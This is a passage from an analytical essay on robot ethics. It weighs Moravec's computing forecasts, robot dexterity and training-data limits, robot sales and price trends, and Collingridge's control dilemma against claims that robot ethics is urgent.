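The GeForce RTX 5090, a graphics card for gamers, can do 104.8 trillion operations a second on 32-bit numbers, according to Tom's Hardware's *RTX 5090*. That is close to the speed Moravec thought would match a brain, which was also the extreme amount he imagined giving to a few researchers. The card launched at $1,999, roughly $1,000 in 1998 dollars. In August 2026, TweakTown reported that prices in ten countries averaged about 136% above the list price, or around $4,700, because AI companies were buying up memory. The Next Web found one version at $4,982.

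A robot needs a computer that it can carry and power. The chip maker NVIDIA sells the Jetson Thor for humanoid robots. NVIDIA's *Jetson Thor Developer Kit* advertises 2,070 trillion operations a second, a power draw of 40 to 130 watts and a price of $5,499. The kit cost $3,499 before NVIDIA raised its prices, as Notebookcheck's *Nvidia quietly increases Jetson prices by up to 101%* reported in July 2026. The module that manufacturers buy in bulk went from $2,999 to $4,999, and the old Jetson Nano module doubled in price, from $99 to $199, with no change to the hardware. Observers blamed the cost of memory, and it is unclear whether the increases will last.

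The Thor's rated speed is twenty times Moravec's estimate for the brain, but the units differ. His MIPS figures came from benchmark programs that also tested a computer's memory, while manufacturers quote the peak rate of the arithmetic circuits alone. That peak also depends on which arithmetic they count. NVIDIA had first promised 800 trillion operations a second for the Thor, using 8-bit numbers. According to *NVIDIA Tells Resellers to Open Jetson AGX Thor Developer Kit Orders*, the later figure of 2,070 trillion counts operations on 4-bit numbers, which can take only 16 values, in a "sparse" mode that skips some of the zeros. The gaming card's rating varies even more. NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 5090* lists 3,352 trillion "AI" operations a second, 32 times the figure for 32-bit arithmetic.

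Memory is much further behind. According to NVIDIA, the gaming card has 32 gigabytes and the Thor has 128. Moravec estimated the brain's memory at 100,000 gigabytes, about 3,000 times as much as the card's and 800 times as much as the Thor's. He thought a computer with too little memory for its speed would seem fast but could run only small programs.

Moravec's forecast of processor speed has therefore held up rather well, though it was graphics hardware that reached his target. When Clemmensen argued for specialised chips in 1998, Moravec granted that graphics hardware was a good example but thought its advantage might be fleeting.

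The universal robots are a harder test of premise 2, because Moravec expected them to need only 10,000 MIPS for almost any simple chore. The Thor's advertised speed is about 200,000 times that. Even if it takes a hundred of its 4-bit operations to do the work of one ordinary instruction, a robot can now carry 2,000 times the computing he thought necessary. If the premise held as he stated it, general-purpose household robots would have been on sale for years.

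### What robots can do reliably

Most humanoid robots are still learning, either in simulators or with people operating them remotely, according to Scientific American. The robots that work dependably without much help have narrower jobs. Robot taxis carry passengers in several American cities, with people on call to advise them remotely. Factory arms weld and paint, and warehouse robots move goods and pack boxes.

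Goldberg (2025), in *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, gave unusually concrete figures for one such job, sorting parcels. Ken Goldberg is a roboticist at Berkeley and a co-founder of Ambi Robotics, whose machines sorted more than 100 million parcels over four years and recorded 22 years of robot data. If those 22 years cover all the sorting, each machine handled about 500 parcels an hour. Goldberg says a machine drops a parcel a few times an hour, which would be a failure rate of around 1% or less.

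How reliable a robot must be depends on the job. Moravec recalled that customers in the 1990s rejected mobile robots that worked perfectly for a month and then got stuck in a corner or fell down the stairs. They wanted at least six months between mistakes. Ambi's machines make mistakes every hour but are still useful, because dropping a parcel does little harm and an operator can help. A robot that lifted patients out of bed would be unacceptable if it failed that often.

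Robots have also learned some household tasks. Usually, a person guides a robot through a 10-to-30-second activity hundreds of times, and engineers train a neural network to imitate the recordings. Brooks's *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* quotes at length the roboticist Benjie Holson, who credits this method with real progress on messy tasks such as folding towels and T-shirts. Older methods struggled with cloth because it can crumple in countless ways. Holson guesses from videos that the robots are precise to between one and three centimetres, which is good enough for towels. He has also drawn up fifteen challenges for humanoids that any eight-year-old could manage, including hanging up a shirt with one sleeve inside out and cleaning peanut butter off one's own hand.

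Experts disagree about how soon robots will do such things. Jensen Huang, the head of NVIDIA, told journalists in March 2025 that capable humanoids were a few years away. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who ran a humanoid laboratory at MIT, wrote in September 2025 that the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years off. Both have money at stake. Huang's company sells computers for humanoids, and Brooks's makes wheeled warehouse robots that compete with humanoids for investment. Brooks also based his estimate on one of his own rules of thumb rather than a measured trend.

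### Moravec's paradox

Moravec's paradox is the observation that many tasks people find hard, such as long division, are easy for computers, while many that people do without thinking, such as picking up a cup, are hard for them. Moravec explained this by evolution. Our ancestors depended on seeing and moving well for hundreds of millions of years, so people are "veteran overachievers" at both. Early computers outperformed people at arithmetic because it is a recent and awkward skill for humans, whose brains use tens of billions of neurons to process about one digit a second.

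On this account, the difficulty of a task depends mostly on how much computing power it requires, so more computing power should overcome it. Moravec compared human skills to a landscape that computers were slowly flooding. Arithmetic lay in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. He expected the water to cover the peaks within fifty years.

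Progress has not followed that map very closely. Goldberg writes that models trained on text and images from the internet can now pass the Turing test, which requires a machine to converse well enough to be taken for a person. Text conversation is only part of social interaction, but machines seem to have mastered it well before hand-eye coordination. One explanation is that people had already put enormous amounts of written conversation online but had recorded almost nothing about how a hand uses touch to grasp a cup. If so, a skill's place on the map depends on the available data as well as the computing it requires.

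### Touch, hands and motors

Brooks thinks touch is what robots lack. He describes an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden, in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbled repeatedly and took about four times as long. No robot hand comes close to the human hand's sense of touch. A human hand has about 17,000 sensors for light touch, around 1,000 of them at the tip of each finger, and some respond to the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip.

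Brooks concedes that learning from large amounts of data transformed speech recognition, image labelling and language processing, to his astonishment. But he argues that engineers first had to prepare the data with techniques they had developed over decades for storing and sending sound, pictures and text. Nobody has comparable techniques for recording touch and playing it back. He therefore expects companies such as Figure and Tesla, which train humanoids largely on video of people working, to be disappointed. He also suspects that the robots are learning the wrong thing, because most current systems learn to go directly from sensor readings to the next movement, whereas people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it.

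The match experiment shows how heavily people rely on touch, but it doesn't prove that machines must. A robot could have cameras in its fingers or use a different tool, and the woman did eventually light the match. The evidence about robot hands is more direct. Robots have gripped objects with two parallel fingers since the mid-1960s, and this is still the most common method, alongside suction cups. Researchers have built many hands with jointed fingers, but according to Brooks none has been strong and durable enough for industrial use.

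Moravec had assumed that bodies were not the problem, and the Foresight Institute's visitor thought that watchmakers and machinists could have built a human-sized mechanical body in 1900. Remote operation can test this. If a skilled person can do a job by controlling a robot, the robot's body is adequate for that job and only its control is lacking. Operators can fold towels this way, but they usually cannot do finer work, because they cannot feel what the robot touches and can do little more with its fingers than open and close them. Better controls might show that existing hands can do more, but faster processors would not give operators a sense of touch.

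Motors and batteries do not shrink as transistors do, because lifting a box takes the same force however intelligent the robot is. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes Brooks as saying that today's machines are perhaps four times as large as they need to be to lift what people lift, so their price might eventually fall fourfold, the equivalent of two doublings, but no further. Computing also drains the battery. A Thor running at its full 130 watts would empty a robot's one-kilowatt-hour battery in under eight hours, even if the robot never moved.

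### The data gap

Goldberg puts more weight on the shortage of training data. A person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large model. To train a robot in the same way, engineers need video matched with the exact movements of the robot's motors. As of August 2025, the largest reported collection of this data from remotely operated robots covered about one year. At that rate, he wrote, a general-purpose robot would be ready in 100,000 years.

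Other sources of data have drawbacks. Simulators work well for flying, walking and backflips, but badly for handling objects, where friction and tiny deformations matter. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, including people cooking and folding laundry, but nobody can yet recover finger movements from flat images precisely enough to train robots.

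The size of the data gap is a poor guide to how long it will last. One robot running continuously would need 100,000 years to fill it, but 10,000 robots would need only ten. If the largest collection doubled every year, it would reach the target in about 17 years. No one knows whether robots need as much data as language models did. The main difficulty is that companies will not deploy 10,000 general-purpose robots until the robots are useful, and the robots may not become useful without the data they would collect.

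Goldberg's solution is to start with robots that do one job. Ambi and the robot-taxi company Waymo combine learned models with older engineering methods, such as explicit geometry and motion planning, to make machines reliable enough to sell. The machines then collect data as they work, and engineers use it to improve them and add related skills, as Ambi did when it went from sorting parcels to stacking them.

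### The case from robot learning

Researchers who expect faster progress often cite *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton. He argued that general methods that exploit more computing power have repeatedly beaten methods that rely on human knowledge of a problem. As a claim about the long run, this is close to premise 2, and Goldberg accepts it. He expects that learned models will eventually overtake traditional engineering and that general-purpose robots will become common, but he disagrees with the optimists about when. The Robot Report describes a heated debate among leading roboticists over whether to focus on collecting data or on engineering.

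The results so far give the optimists some support. Robots have learned from demonstration to handle cloth in ways that programmers had failed to code by hand, and Goldberg calls the first results from models trained on the year-long data collection intriguing. But he gives no success rates, and a promising laboratory result falls far short of a parcel sorter's record over 100 million attempts. Academic groups are also trying to collect the data that Brooks says is missing. In May 2025 a workshop gave its best-paper prize to an MIT group that had attached a robot hand to a glove. The wearer moves the robot's fingers by moving their own and feels the forces on its joints, while sensors record what the robot hand touches.

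Some roboticists are also still short of computing power. Sebastian Scherer of Carnegie Mellon, whose robots search for and assess casualties, told NVIDIA that his team can do only as much as its computers allow. He said vision programs used to be too slow for robots to make decisions in real time, and he expected the Thor to improve his models' performance. NVIDIA published his remarks to sell the Thor, but they fit Willow Garage's experience with the graphics chip.

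### A failed forecast or a shorter warning

One interpretation of this record is that computing power was necessary for capable robots but not sufficient. Vision and navigation improved when computers became fast enough, as Moravec said they would. Object handling improved less because it also needed hands, touch and data. A defender of urgent ethics who accepts this interpretation can no longer use a chart of computing power to predict when capable robots will arrive.

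The other interpretation is that robots can already carry far more computing power than a simple chore requires, and lack only a method that works. Once somebody found one, nobody would have to wait for better chips. In 1998 Moravec described how a factory could train a program on a computer a thousand times as powerful as any robot's, then copy the result into every robot it sold. A fleet of robots could acquire a skill overnight this way, without each having to learn it separately as people do. If this interpretation is right, slow progress so far doesn't imply a long wait, and ethicists might get less warning than a smooth trend would have given them.

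Speech recognition, image labelling and language processing all improved abruptly in this way, and experts such as Brooks did not expect it. But programs for those tasks could run on computers that people already owned. New software can't add fingers to a robot, and manufacturers would need years to develop and build better hands. Makers of reliable robots have also had to find and fix one kind of failure after another in real workplaces, which takes time. And if Scherer's experience is typical, the most ambitious programs already use all the computing power a robot can carry, so robots may have less to spare than Moravec's figures suggest.

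A sudden jump in ability is therefore most plausible for robots whose bodies are already good enough for the job, such as vehicles, drones, wheeled carriers and arms with simple grippers. New software could expand what these machines can do within months. More warning signs would probably appear before robots could dress a child or cook in a stranger's kitchen: jointed hands durable enough for factory work, large collections of touch data, and robots that work for months without a person stepping in.

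## From capable robots to common robots

A robot that could safely dress a child would raise few public questions if it cost as much as a house and only a dozen hospitals owned one. Premise 3 of the trend argument is that capable robots will soon be cheap and numerous, and will work where they can do serious harm. Writers on robot ethics have mostly supported this premise with market evidence, namely falling prices, rising sales and a comparison with the personal computer.

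### Four versions of the argument

Bill Gates, then chairman of Microsoft, made the comparison famous in *A Robot in Every Home* (Gates, 2007). He wrote that robotics was developing much as the computer business had thirty years earlier. He compared the robots in car factories to mainframes, and listed bomb-disposal machines, robot vacuum cleaners and toys among the new industry's niche products. Robot builders had no standard operating software, so they usually had to start each design from scratch. Gates believed that Microsoft BASIC, a programming language that ran on many kinds of machine, had solved this problem for computers. He hoped that a new Microsoft toolkit would do the same for robots, so he had a commercial interest in the comparison.

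Gates also pointed to falling prices. A megahertz of processing power had cost more than $7,000 in 1970 and now cost pennies. Laser range finders, which robots use to measure distances, had dropped from about $10,000 to about $2,000 in a few years. He admitted that nobody could be certain when, or even whether, robotics would take off, but he quoted bold forecasts. The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, had counted about two million personal robots in use in 2004 and expected another seven million by 2008. South Korea's Ministry of Information and Communication hoped to put a robot in every home by 2013. The Japanese Robot Association predicted that personal robots would be a $50 billion-a-year industry by 2025, up from about $5 billion.

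Gates was writing about business, but similar figures soon appeared in work on ethics. In *The Ethical Frontiers of Robotics*, Sharkey (2008), a computer scientist at Sheffield, estimated that there were 5.5 million service robots, which do useful jobs for people outside manufacturing, compared with a million industrial robots. He expected 11.5 million service robots by 2011. Robots were 80% cheaper in 2006 than in 1990, he added, so service robots were about to enter people's lives in unprecedented numbers. He was most concerned about robots that look after children and the elderly, and about robot weapons. He wanted scientists and the public to work out guidelines before the guidelines "set themselves".

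In 2011 Lin, Abney and Bekey extended Gates's comparison to ethics. They argued that if robotics develops as computing did, it will bring comparable social and ethical problems, and that dealing with them early should reduce the harm. This argument depends on how well the comparison holds.

The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), a resolution asking the European Commission to propose legislation, noted in its recitals that robot sales had grown by an average of 17% a year between 2010 and 2014, and by 29% in 2014 alone. According to the summary on the Parliament's website, *Civil law rules on robotics*, robotics and AI raised legal and ethical issues that required "a prompt intervention at EU level".

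These four texts are not four independent pieces of evidence. Lin, Abney and Bekey relied on Gates, and both Gates and Sharkey took sales figures from the International Federation of Robotics, whose members include robot manufacturers.

### What became of the forecasts

South Korea did not have a robot in every home by 2013, and the goal had never been very realistic. The country had about 17 million households, nearly twice the number of personal robots that the International Federation of Robotics expected worldwide by 2008. South Korea does lead the world in factory robots, with 1,066 for every 10,000 manufacturing employees, seven times the world average of 152 (International Federation of Robotics, 2026). This is about one robot for every nine workers. In 2007 Gates had given one for every ten as the figure for car manufacturing alone.

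The federation's forecast for 2008 also seems to have been too high. Adding seven million personal robots to the two million in 2004 would have made nine million, but Sharkey's total for 2008 was only 5.5 million, even though he included robots for professional use. The federation may have changed its definitions in between, so the size of the shortfall is uncertain.

The number of robots eventually exceeded Sharkey's forecast. Manufacturers sold almost 34.2 million consumer robots in 2025 alone, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%*. That is about three times the total he had expected to exist by 2011.

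The market probably fell well short of the $50 billion in the Japanese forecast. For 34.2 million robots to bring in that much, they would have to sell for an average of nearly $1,500 each. Most are household machines, chiefly vacuum cleaners, which usually cost much less. The federation surveys only a sample of manufacturers, so actual sales were higher than 34.2 million, but probably not by enough to make up the difference. For comparison, industrial robots are far more expensive, and the International Federation of Robotics' *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026) gives a record value of $16.7 billion for their installations.

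Vacuum cleaners also dominated the earlier counts, along with toys. Gates had predicted that most robots would be specialised devices that looked nothing like people, and that owners probably wouldn't even call them robots. This suited his argument about a new industry, but it weakens the inference Sharkey drew from similar figures. Buying a robot to clean the floor does not show that someone is willing to leave a child with one, and the vacuum cleaner's success does not show that engineers can build a good robot nanny.

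The European Parliament's figures described a different part of the market, factory robots, since its recital named car-parts suppliers and the electronics industry as the main sources of growth. The resolution itself also covered care robots, medical robots and self-driving vehicles. Growth later slowed. At 17% a year, annual sales would have grown nearly fivefold in the decade after 2014, but according to the International Federation of Robotics, factories installed 542,000 robots in 2024, somewhat more than double the number ten years earlier.

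### How fast robots are spreading

A yearly growth rate g gives a doubling time of

T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

so growth of 11% a year doubles a quantity in a little under seven years. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, published in September 2026, reports growth of 11% in industrial installations in 2025, to just over 600,000. The number of industrial robots in operation rose by 9% to five million. Sales of professional service robots, which move goods, clean offices and guide visitors, rose by 24% to almost 250,000. A year earlier, the International Federation of Robotics' *service robots see global growth boom* had reported growth of only 9% for them.

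| What is growing | Growth in 2024 | Doubling time at that rate | Growth in 2025 | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots installed per year | – | – | 11% | 6.6 years |
| Industrial robots in operation | – | – | 9% | 8 years |
| Professional service robots sold per year | 9% | 8 years | 24% | 3.2 years |
| Consumer robots sold per year | 11% | 6.6 years | 37% | 2.2 years |

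The doubling times for service and consumer robots are very unstable. At the 2024 growth rate, there would be ten times as many professional service robots in about 27 years, but at the 2025 rate it would take only about 11. Part of the difference may come from the survey. The International Federation of Robotics based its service-robot figures on 238 suppliers, does not scale them up to the whole industry, and surveys a different mix of firms each year. It strongly discourages comparing one annual report with another. The growth rates are still the best available, but they don't justify a forecast to the nearest decade.

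Figures for industrial robots are more complete and go back further. The number in operation more than doubled in seven years, an average annual rate roughly in line with growth in 2025. Annual installations have grown less steadily. They stayed slightly above 500,000 for four years, then jumped in 2025. The International Federation of Robotics forecasts 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. That is growth of about 7% a year, a rate at which installations would double in ten years.

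Almost all the growth in 2025 took place in China, which installed 354,000 industrial robots, 20% more than in 2024. The rest of the world installed about 247,000 in both years. The United States installed 12% more, but Japan installed 19% fewer. Installations also fell in Germany, Italy, France and Spain, the four EU countries for which the federation gives figures. As of 2026, the latest sales figures from those four countries do not support the Parliament's argument.

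All these doubling times are longer than the ones for computing. Operations per dollar for AI chips have recently doubled every 1.7 years, and the computing power of all AI chips sold has doubled every nine months. If robots spread at the rates in the table, the hardware trend cannot justify the word "soon" in premise 3. A doubling time of six or seven years would still turn five million factory robots into about forty million in twenty years, but legislators could watch this large change as it happened.

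### Counting humanoids

Most people picture a humanoid when they imagine a general-purpose household robot, and humanoids have attracted billions of dollars in investment. The International Federation of Robotics counted them for the first time in 2026 and found that companies worldwide had sold about 7,000 in 2025, roughly one for every 85 industrial robots that factories installed.

The Chinese manufacturer Unitree alone reported more than 5,500 that year, according to China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026). The federation's count and Unitree's overlap only in part, so they don't show that Unitree had nearly 80% of the market. The federation's figure covers full-size humanoids taller than 140 centimetres. Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics IPO Reaches Key Milestone* describes two of Unitree's four models as full-size, and the company's growth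 since 2024 has come largely from smaller ones. The federation also counts humanoids without legs, according to Reuters' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*, whereas Unitree's figure leaves out robots with two arms on a wheeled base. The number of humanoids of every size must therefore be well above 7,000.

Unitree's figures for 2025 differ slightly. Its prospectus for a stock-market listing gives sales of 5,632 humanoids from 2023 to 2025. It sold five in 2023 and 410 in 2024, which leaves about 5,200 for 2025. Its higher figure of 5,500 counts shipments, and perhaps some robots left the factory before the company could record a sale.

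How buyers used the humanoids matters more for premise 3. The federation says the 7,000 humanoids were intended for commercial and professional work, but its secretary general, Susanne Bieller, told Reuters that many were not doing productive work. Research institutions had bought some, and companies had bought others to generate data for AI models. Carmakers, among the most important early customers, were testing a few robots or a few dozen in their plants. The federation says that most current uses are specialised and that people often have to operate the robots remotely.

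Sales of this kind are partly an investment in future capability, because buying robots is one way to collect training data. A company that buys 500 humanoids to record their movements adds as much to the sales figures as one that has found 500 jobs for them. If the data leads to reliable robots, today's sales will have been an early sign of wider adoption. If it doesn't, sales could collapse once research budgets run out.

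Bank of America's researchers expect manufacturers to ship 90,000 humanoids in 2026 and 1.2 million by 2030. Shipments would have to double about every 13 months, faster than any category in the table. The estimate for 2026 is also about 13 times the International Federation of Robotics' count for 2025, although the bank may well be counting smaller robots that the federation leaves out. The bank's forecasts, much like those Gates quoted in 2007, come from people who follow an exciting new market. The federation is more cautious and says that safety standards, high training and maintenance costs and the lack of a strong business case still limit adoption.

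### What a falling price shows

Unitree is also the best example of how quickly humanoids are getting cheaper. In 2023 it sold five humanoids, all full-size H1s, for nearly 600,000 yuan each (about $85,000). Yicai Global's *Unitree Robotics Files for USD608 Million IPO in Shanghai* reports that humanoids brought in 52% of the company's revenue in the first three quarters of 2025. If they kept that share all year, Unitree earned about 880 million yuan from them, or between 160,000 and 170,000 yuan per robot. By that estimate, the average price fell by about 72% in two years.

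The average price alone cannot show how much of the 72% fall came from price cuts and how much from a shift to smaller robots. Unitree introduced the medium-sized G1, which now starts at 85,000 yuan, in 2024, and the compact R1 later. Suppose that no price had ever changed, and that in 2025 the company sold 16 H1s at 600,000 yuan for every 84 G1s at 85,000. The average would be about 167,000 yuan, which would account for the whole 72% fall. The real mix of models was more complicated.

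It also can't show how much cheaper the robots became to make. Unitree's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, rose to 60% in its core business in 2025. If humanoids earned the same margin, an average one cost about 67,000 yuan to produce. If production costs had fallen by only 15% since 2023, the first H1s would have cost about 79,000 yuan to make and sold for more than seven times that. Such a markup is high but possible for the first five units of a new product. In that case, most of the price fall would have come from a shrinking markup and very little from better manufacturing.

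Another 72% off the 2025 average would bring the price to about 47,000 yuan, well below the estimated cost of 67,000, so Unitree could not repeat the fall without cheaper production or another change of model. Fitting Wright's law to the average prices would obscure this limit. Unitree's total output of humanoids doubled about ten times between 2023 and 2025, so the price appears to have fallen by 12% with each doubling. But Wright's law was meant for a single design, and the H1 and the G1 are different designs.

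Low prices are even weaker evidence of capability. Yicai Global gives a starting price of 29,900 yuan, or $4,300, for the R1 Air. That is less than the $4,999 that NVIDIA charges manufacturers for its most powerful robot computer, so the R1 Air almost certainly has a much weaker computer. It may be excellent for a university course, but a defender of premise 3 needs robots that are both cheap and capable, and cannot cite the price of one model and the abilities of another.

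Unitree's robot dogs have a longer sales record, and their price has fallen more slowly. The company sold 2,403 in 2022 at an average price of 38,600 yuan. In the first three quarters of 2025 it sold 17,946, and its revenue shares imply an average price of about 27,000 yuan. That is a fall of about 30% in three years, and at that pace the price would halve every five or six years, though here too the models may have changed.

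Sharkey's figure suggests a similar pace. A fall of 80% in 16 years means that prices halved about every seven years. He did not say which robots he meant, but hardly any service robots were on sale in 1990, so he was probably comparing industrial robots. Both records show persistent progress, but it is much slower than in computing, where prices have often halved in two years or less.

### Are robots like computers?

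Gates expected robots to become common because cheap sensors, cheap processing and shared software would arrive together, as the parts of the personal computer had. He did not claim that robot bodies would improve as fast as chips, so his comparison can hold even if motors improve slowly, provided that the rest of it is right.

A lag of thirty years, taken literally, would put robotics in 2026 where computing was in 1996. Roughly a third of American households had a computer in 1996, and many were beginning to go online. The only household robot that has spread on anything near that scale is the vacuum cleaner, which does one job. The computer became so important because one machine could do the accounts, play games and send letters, and its owner could add other uses by buying software.

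That flexibility came from software, which costs almost nothing to copy. Once a company had written a spreadsheet program, each extra copy cost little more than the disk. Robot software is just as cheap to copy, but each new robot also needs motors, joints, sensors and a battery, and somebody has to assemble and repair it. If computing accounts for a quarter of a robot's cost, free computing would make the robot only 25% cheaper. Amdahl's law describes the same kind of limit on how much parallel computing can speed up a program.

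Gates had a partial answer to this problem. He wanted household robots to be simple, inexpensive devices that left vision and navigation to the family's desktop computer over a wireless connection. This would save money on processors, but not on the strong arms a robot needs to lift a patient.

Personal computers and cars were physical products too. Henry Ford cut the price of the Model T by around two-thirds in less than twenty years by making one design in enormous numbers, without the benefit of shrinking transistors. So expensive bodies do not prevent robots from becoming common, but because of them robots will probably spread at the pace of manufactured goods rather than software, with factories, suppliers and repair shops growing alongside them.

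Safety is another difference. When an early home computer crashed, its owner lost an afternoon's work, but a robot strong enough to lift a person can break an arm when its program fails. Hobbyists put up with unreliable computers and helped to improve them, but few parents would tolerate an unreliable machine that bathes their baby. Gates described a robot that falls down the stairs because its program is still processing old sensor readings when a new one shows the edge. His toolkit handled the readings in parallel so that the robot could brake in time. That protects the robot and anyone below, but it prevents only one of the many ways a moving machine can hurt someone.

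This creates a tension within premise 3. The more harm a robot could do in a role, the longer careful buyers, insurers and regulators will take to accept it, and the less likely it is to become common there soon. But some buyers may not be careful. Sharkey warned that because a robot minder keeps a child physically safe, parents could leave the child without human contact for many hours a day, or perhaps for several days. Nobody knew how that would affect the child's development.

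Homes also differ in ways that never mattered to a computer. A word processor uses much the same screen and keyboard in every house, so a company can test it once and sell it everywhere, but a robot has to deal with each family's stairs, rugs, pets and toys. Gates noted that robots had trouble even telling an open door from a window. Factories avoid much of this difficulty by arranging the workplace around the machine, which is one reason five million robots work there. Robot vacuum cleaners avoid it by staying close to the floor and doing a job where missing a corner does no harm.

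Gates thought robotics lacked a common software foundation like the one BASIC had given computing. Within a few years Willow Garage, the company whose staff thought software was their bottleneck, released the Robot Operating System, a free set of tools that laboratories and companies around the world adopted. It spared them from starting every design from scratch, as Gates had hoped. But no boom in household robots followed, which suggests that the missing foundation was only one of several obstacles, and perhaps a minor one compared with the problems of touch, hands and training data.

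The comparison works better as a warning about unexpected uses and problems. In the mid-1970s few people foresaw which uses would make computers popular or what social problems they would cause, and Gates thought the most important uses of robots were equally impossible to predict. Lin, Abney and Bekey could accept every difference described above and still argue that a technology which enters many parts of life will cause problems its makers did not expect. That conclusion is reasonable, but it would hold equally well whether robots became common in 2030 or in 2070.

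### Small numbers in sensitive roles

Defenders of early ethics respond to disappointing sales figures by arguing that even a few robots can matter morally if they are given the wrong jobs. Some problems do depend on numbers. A robot replacing one warehouse worker is a misfortune for that worker, but a million such replacements would be a problem for governments. Other problems are serious from the first case, such as an infant spending most of the day with only a robot for company, or a machine killing a civilian.

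Sharkey's own figures illustrate this. He reported that coalition forces had sent more than 5,000 mobile ground robots to Iraq and Afghanistan, fewer than one for every thousand service robots in his worldwide total. Most did surveillance or disposed of bombs, and the few that carried weapons had not caused any reported deaths. Remotely controlled aircraft had already been involved in strikes that killed many innocent people, including children. A person still decided when to fire, but the armed services were planning machines that could find and destroy targets on their own, which raised moral questions regardless of any sales forecast.

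Surgery is a peaceful example. Manufacturers sold 8,400 surgical robots in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics, about one for every 4,000 consumer robots. If each were used in one operation every working day, about two million patients a year would have robot-assisted surgery. The number of people at risk depends on what a robot does and how often, so a small category can deserve more attention than a large one.

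This reply rescues part of premise 3 but changes the evidence the premise needs. If 5,000 robots are enough to raise an urgent question, it matters little whether sales double in three years or in eight. A writer who gives this reply should show that someone is about to give a robot a particular job, citing a contract, a prototype or a military plan rather than vacuum cleaners. Such evidence is usually easier to check than a forecast for a whole industry, and it indicates which robots to study.

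It also invites the objection that sensitive roles are already overseen. Hospitals have licensing bodies and ethics committees, and armies are bound by the laws of war, so perhaps existing institutions can deal with a small number of robots case by case. Sharkey thought these institutions were inadequate in both of his examples. He argued that no computer could tell a civilian from a combatant at close quarters, and that international law did not define a civilian precisely enough to program. For child-minding robots, he found no legislation or policy guidelines beyond the general law of negligence. No court had yet applied that law to such a robot, and negligence would be hard to prove inside a private home.

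Whether a small number of robots needs early attention therefore depends a good deal on who is watching them. A surgical robot works in front of a trained team that must explain what went wrong, but there may be nobody outside the family who knows how long a robot has been minding a child. Sales statistics are least helpful where few people observe the robots, and the federation's new count of humanoids excludes consumer and military models.

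## What makes an ethical question urgent

An ethical question is urgent when delaying work on it causes a loss that later work cannot recover. The lack of outside oversight is a good reason to worry about robot minders, but it doesn't show whether work on rules for them must begin this year or could wait five years.

Applying this definition means comparing the results of starting work on a question now and starting after a stated delay. If the delay would lead to the same rules and the same amount of harm, the question is not urgent, however much is at stake. The length of the delay also matters, since a question that can safely be put off for a month may not be safe to put off for five years.

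An ethical question is urgent when delay makes it harder to resolve. Suppose a hospital buys robots to lift patients, rebuilds its wards around them and dismisses the staff who did the lifting. A rule that robots may not lift confused patients would have cost the hospital little before the purchase, but would be very expensive afterwards. Delay can also make evidence harder to collect. Researchers who want to know how robot minders affect children need records of children who grew up without them, and will struggle to collect any once most families own one. The question of whether a hotel's robot should have a human name can wait, because the hotel can rename it overnight.

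An ethical question can be urgent even when the events it concerns are far off. A town that wants mature shade trees in thirty years has to plant them soon, because they take decades to grow. Premise 4 of the trend argument is a similar claim about robots, that guidance takes a long time to develop and works better if it exists before robots are widespread.

### The control dilemma

Collingridge's *The social control of technology* (1980) gives the best-known account of why the timing is difficult. Early on, people can change a technology but don't know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so, and by the time they know enough, change has become slow and expensive. The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that a technology's effects are hard to know early because they become evident only as people turn it into products, use it on a large scale and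 build it into social and economic life.

Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 people could easily have changed its design and use, but they could not have foreseen air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. Today everyone knows about the problems and has great difficulty doing anything about them. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, restated the reasoning as a formal argument:

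1. People try to control a technology either by predicting its effects early or by reacting to the effects as they appear.
2. If they predict, they fail because their predictions are unreliable.
3. If they react, they fail because the technology has become too rigid.

Therefore they fail either way.

A technology becomes hard to change, or "entrenched", mainly because other technologies come to depend on it, so that changing one means changing many. Genus and Stirling report in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that Collingridge also blamed competition, which can lead rivals to perfect one design instead of exploring others, and experts who shield a favoured technology from criticism. He described a "hedging circle" in energy planning, in which planners build power stations because they expect demand to grow, and demand then grows because power is available. Similarly, a government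 that expects care robots might train fewer nurses, and the resulting shortage would make the robots necessary.

The dilemma supports only part of premise 4. Early guidance is easier to put into effect, but the people who write it know less, so it may be worse. Brey accepts this risk in order to act before companies have spent billions on one way of building a technology.

Croy mainly objects that the dilemma treats knowledge as all or nothing. The car was new in 1908, but someone predicting the effects of electric cars in 1990 could draw on eighty years of experience with petrol ones. Robots also vary in how much relevant experience we can draw on. The designer of a lifting robot can learn a good deal from hospitals, which already use mechanical hoists and know how patients get hurt in them, but a machine that keeps an infant company all day has no close precedent. Liebert and Schmidt, in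 *Collingridge’s dilemma and technoscience* (2010), identified assumptions about timing, knowledge and power behind the dilemma, and questioned whether they still hold now that science and industry work so differently.

If Croy is right, many robots will go through a period when people know something about their effects and can still change them fairly easily. Whether work on the ethics has to start now depends on when that period ends and how long it takes to produce useful guidance.

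### Moor's case for better ethics

In 2005 the philosopher James Moor published an essay that encouraged ethicists to study technologies still in development. In a later version, the book chapter *Why We Need Better Ethics for Emerging Technologies* (2009), he wrote that the variety of new technologies should give people "a sense of urgency" about the ethics. Moor was thinking mainly of genetics, nanotechnology and neurotechnology, but his reasoning also applies to robots.

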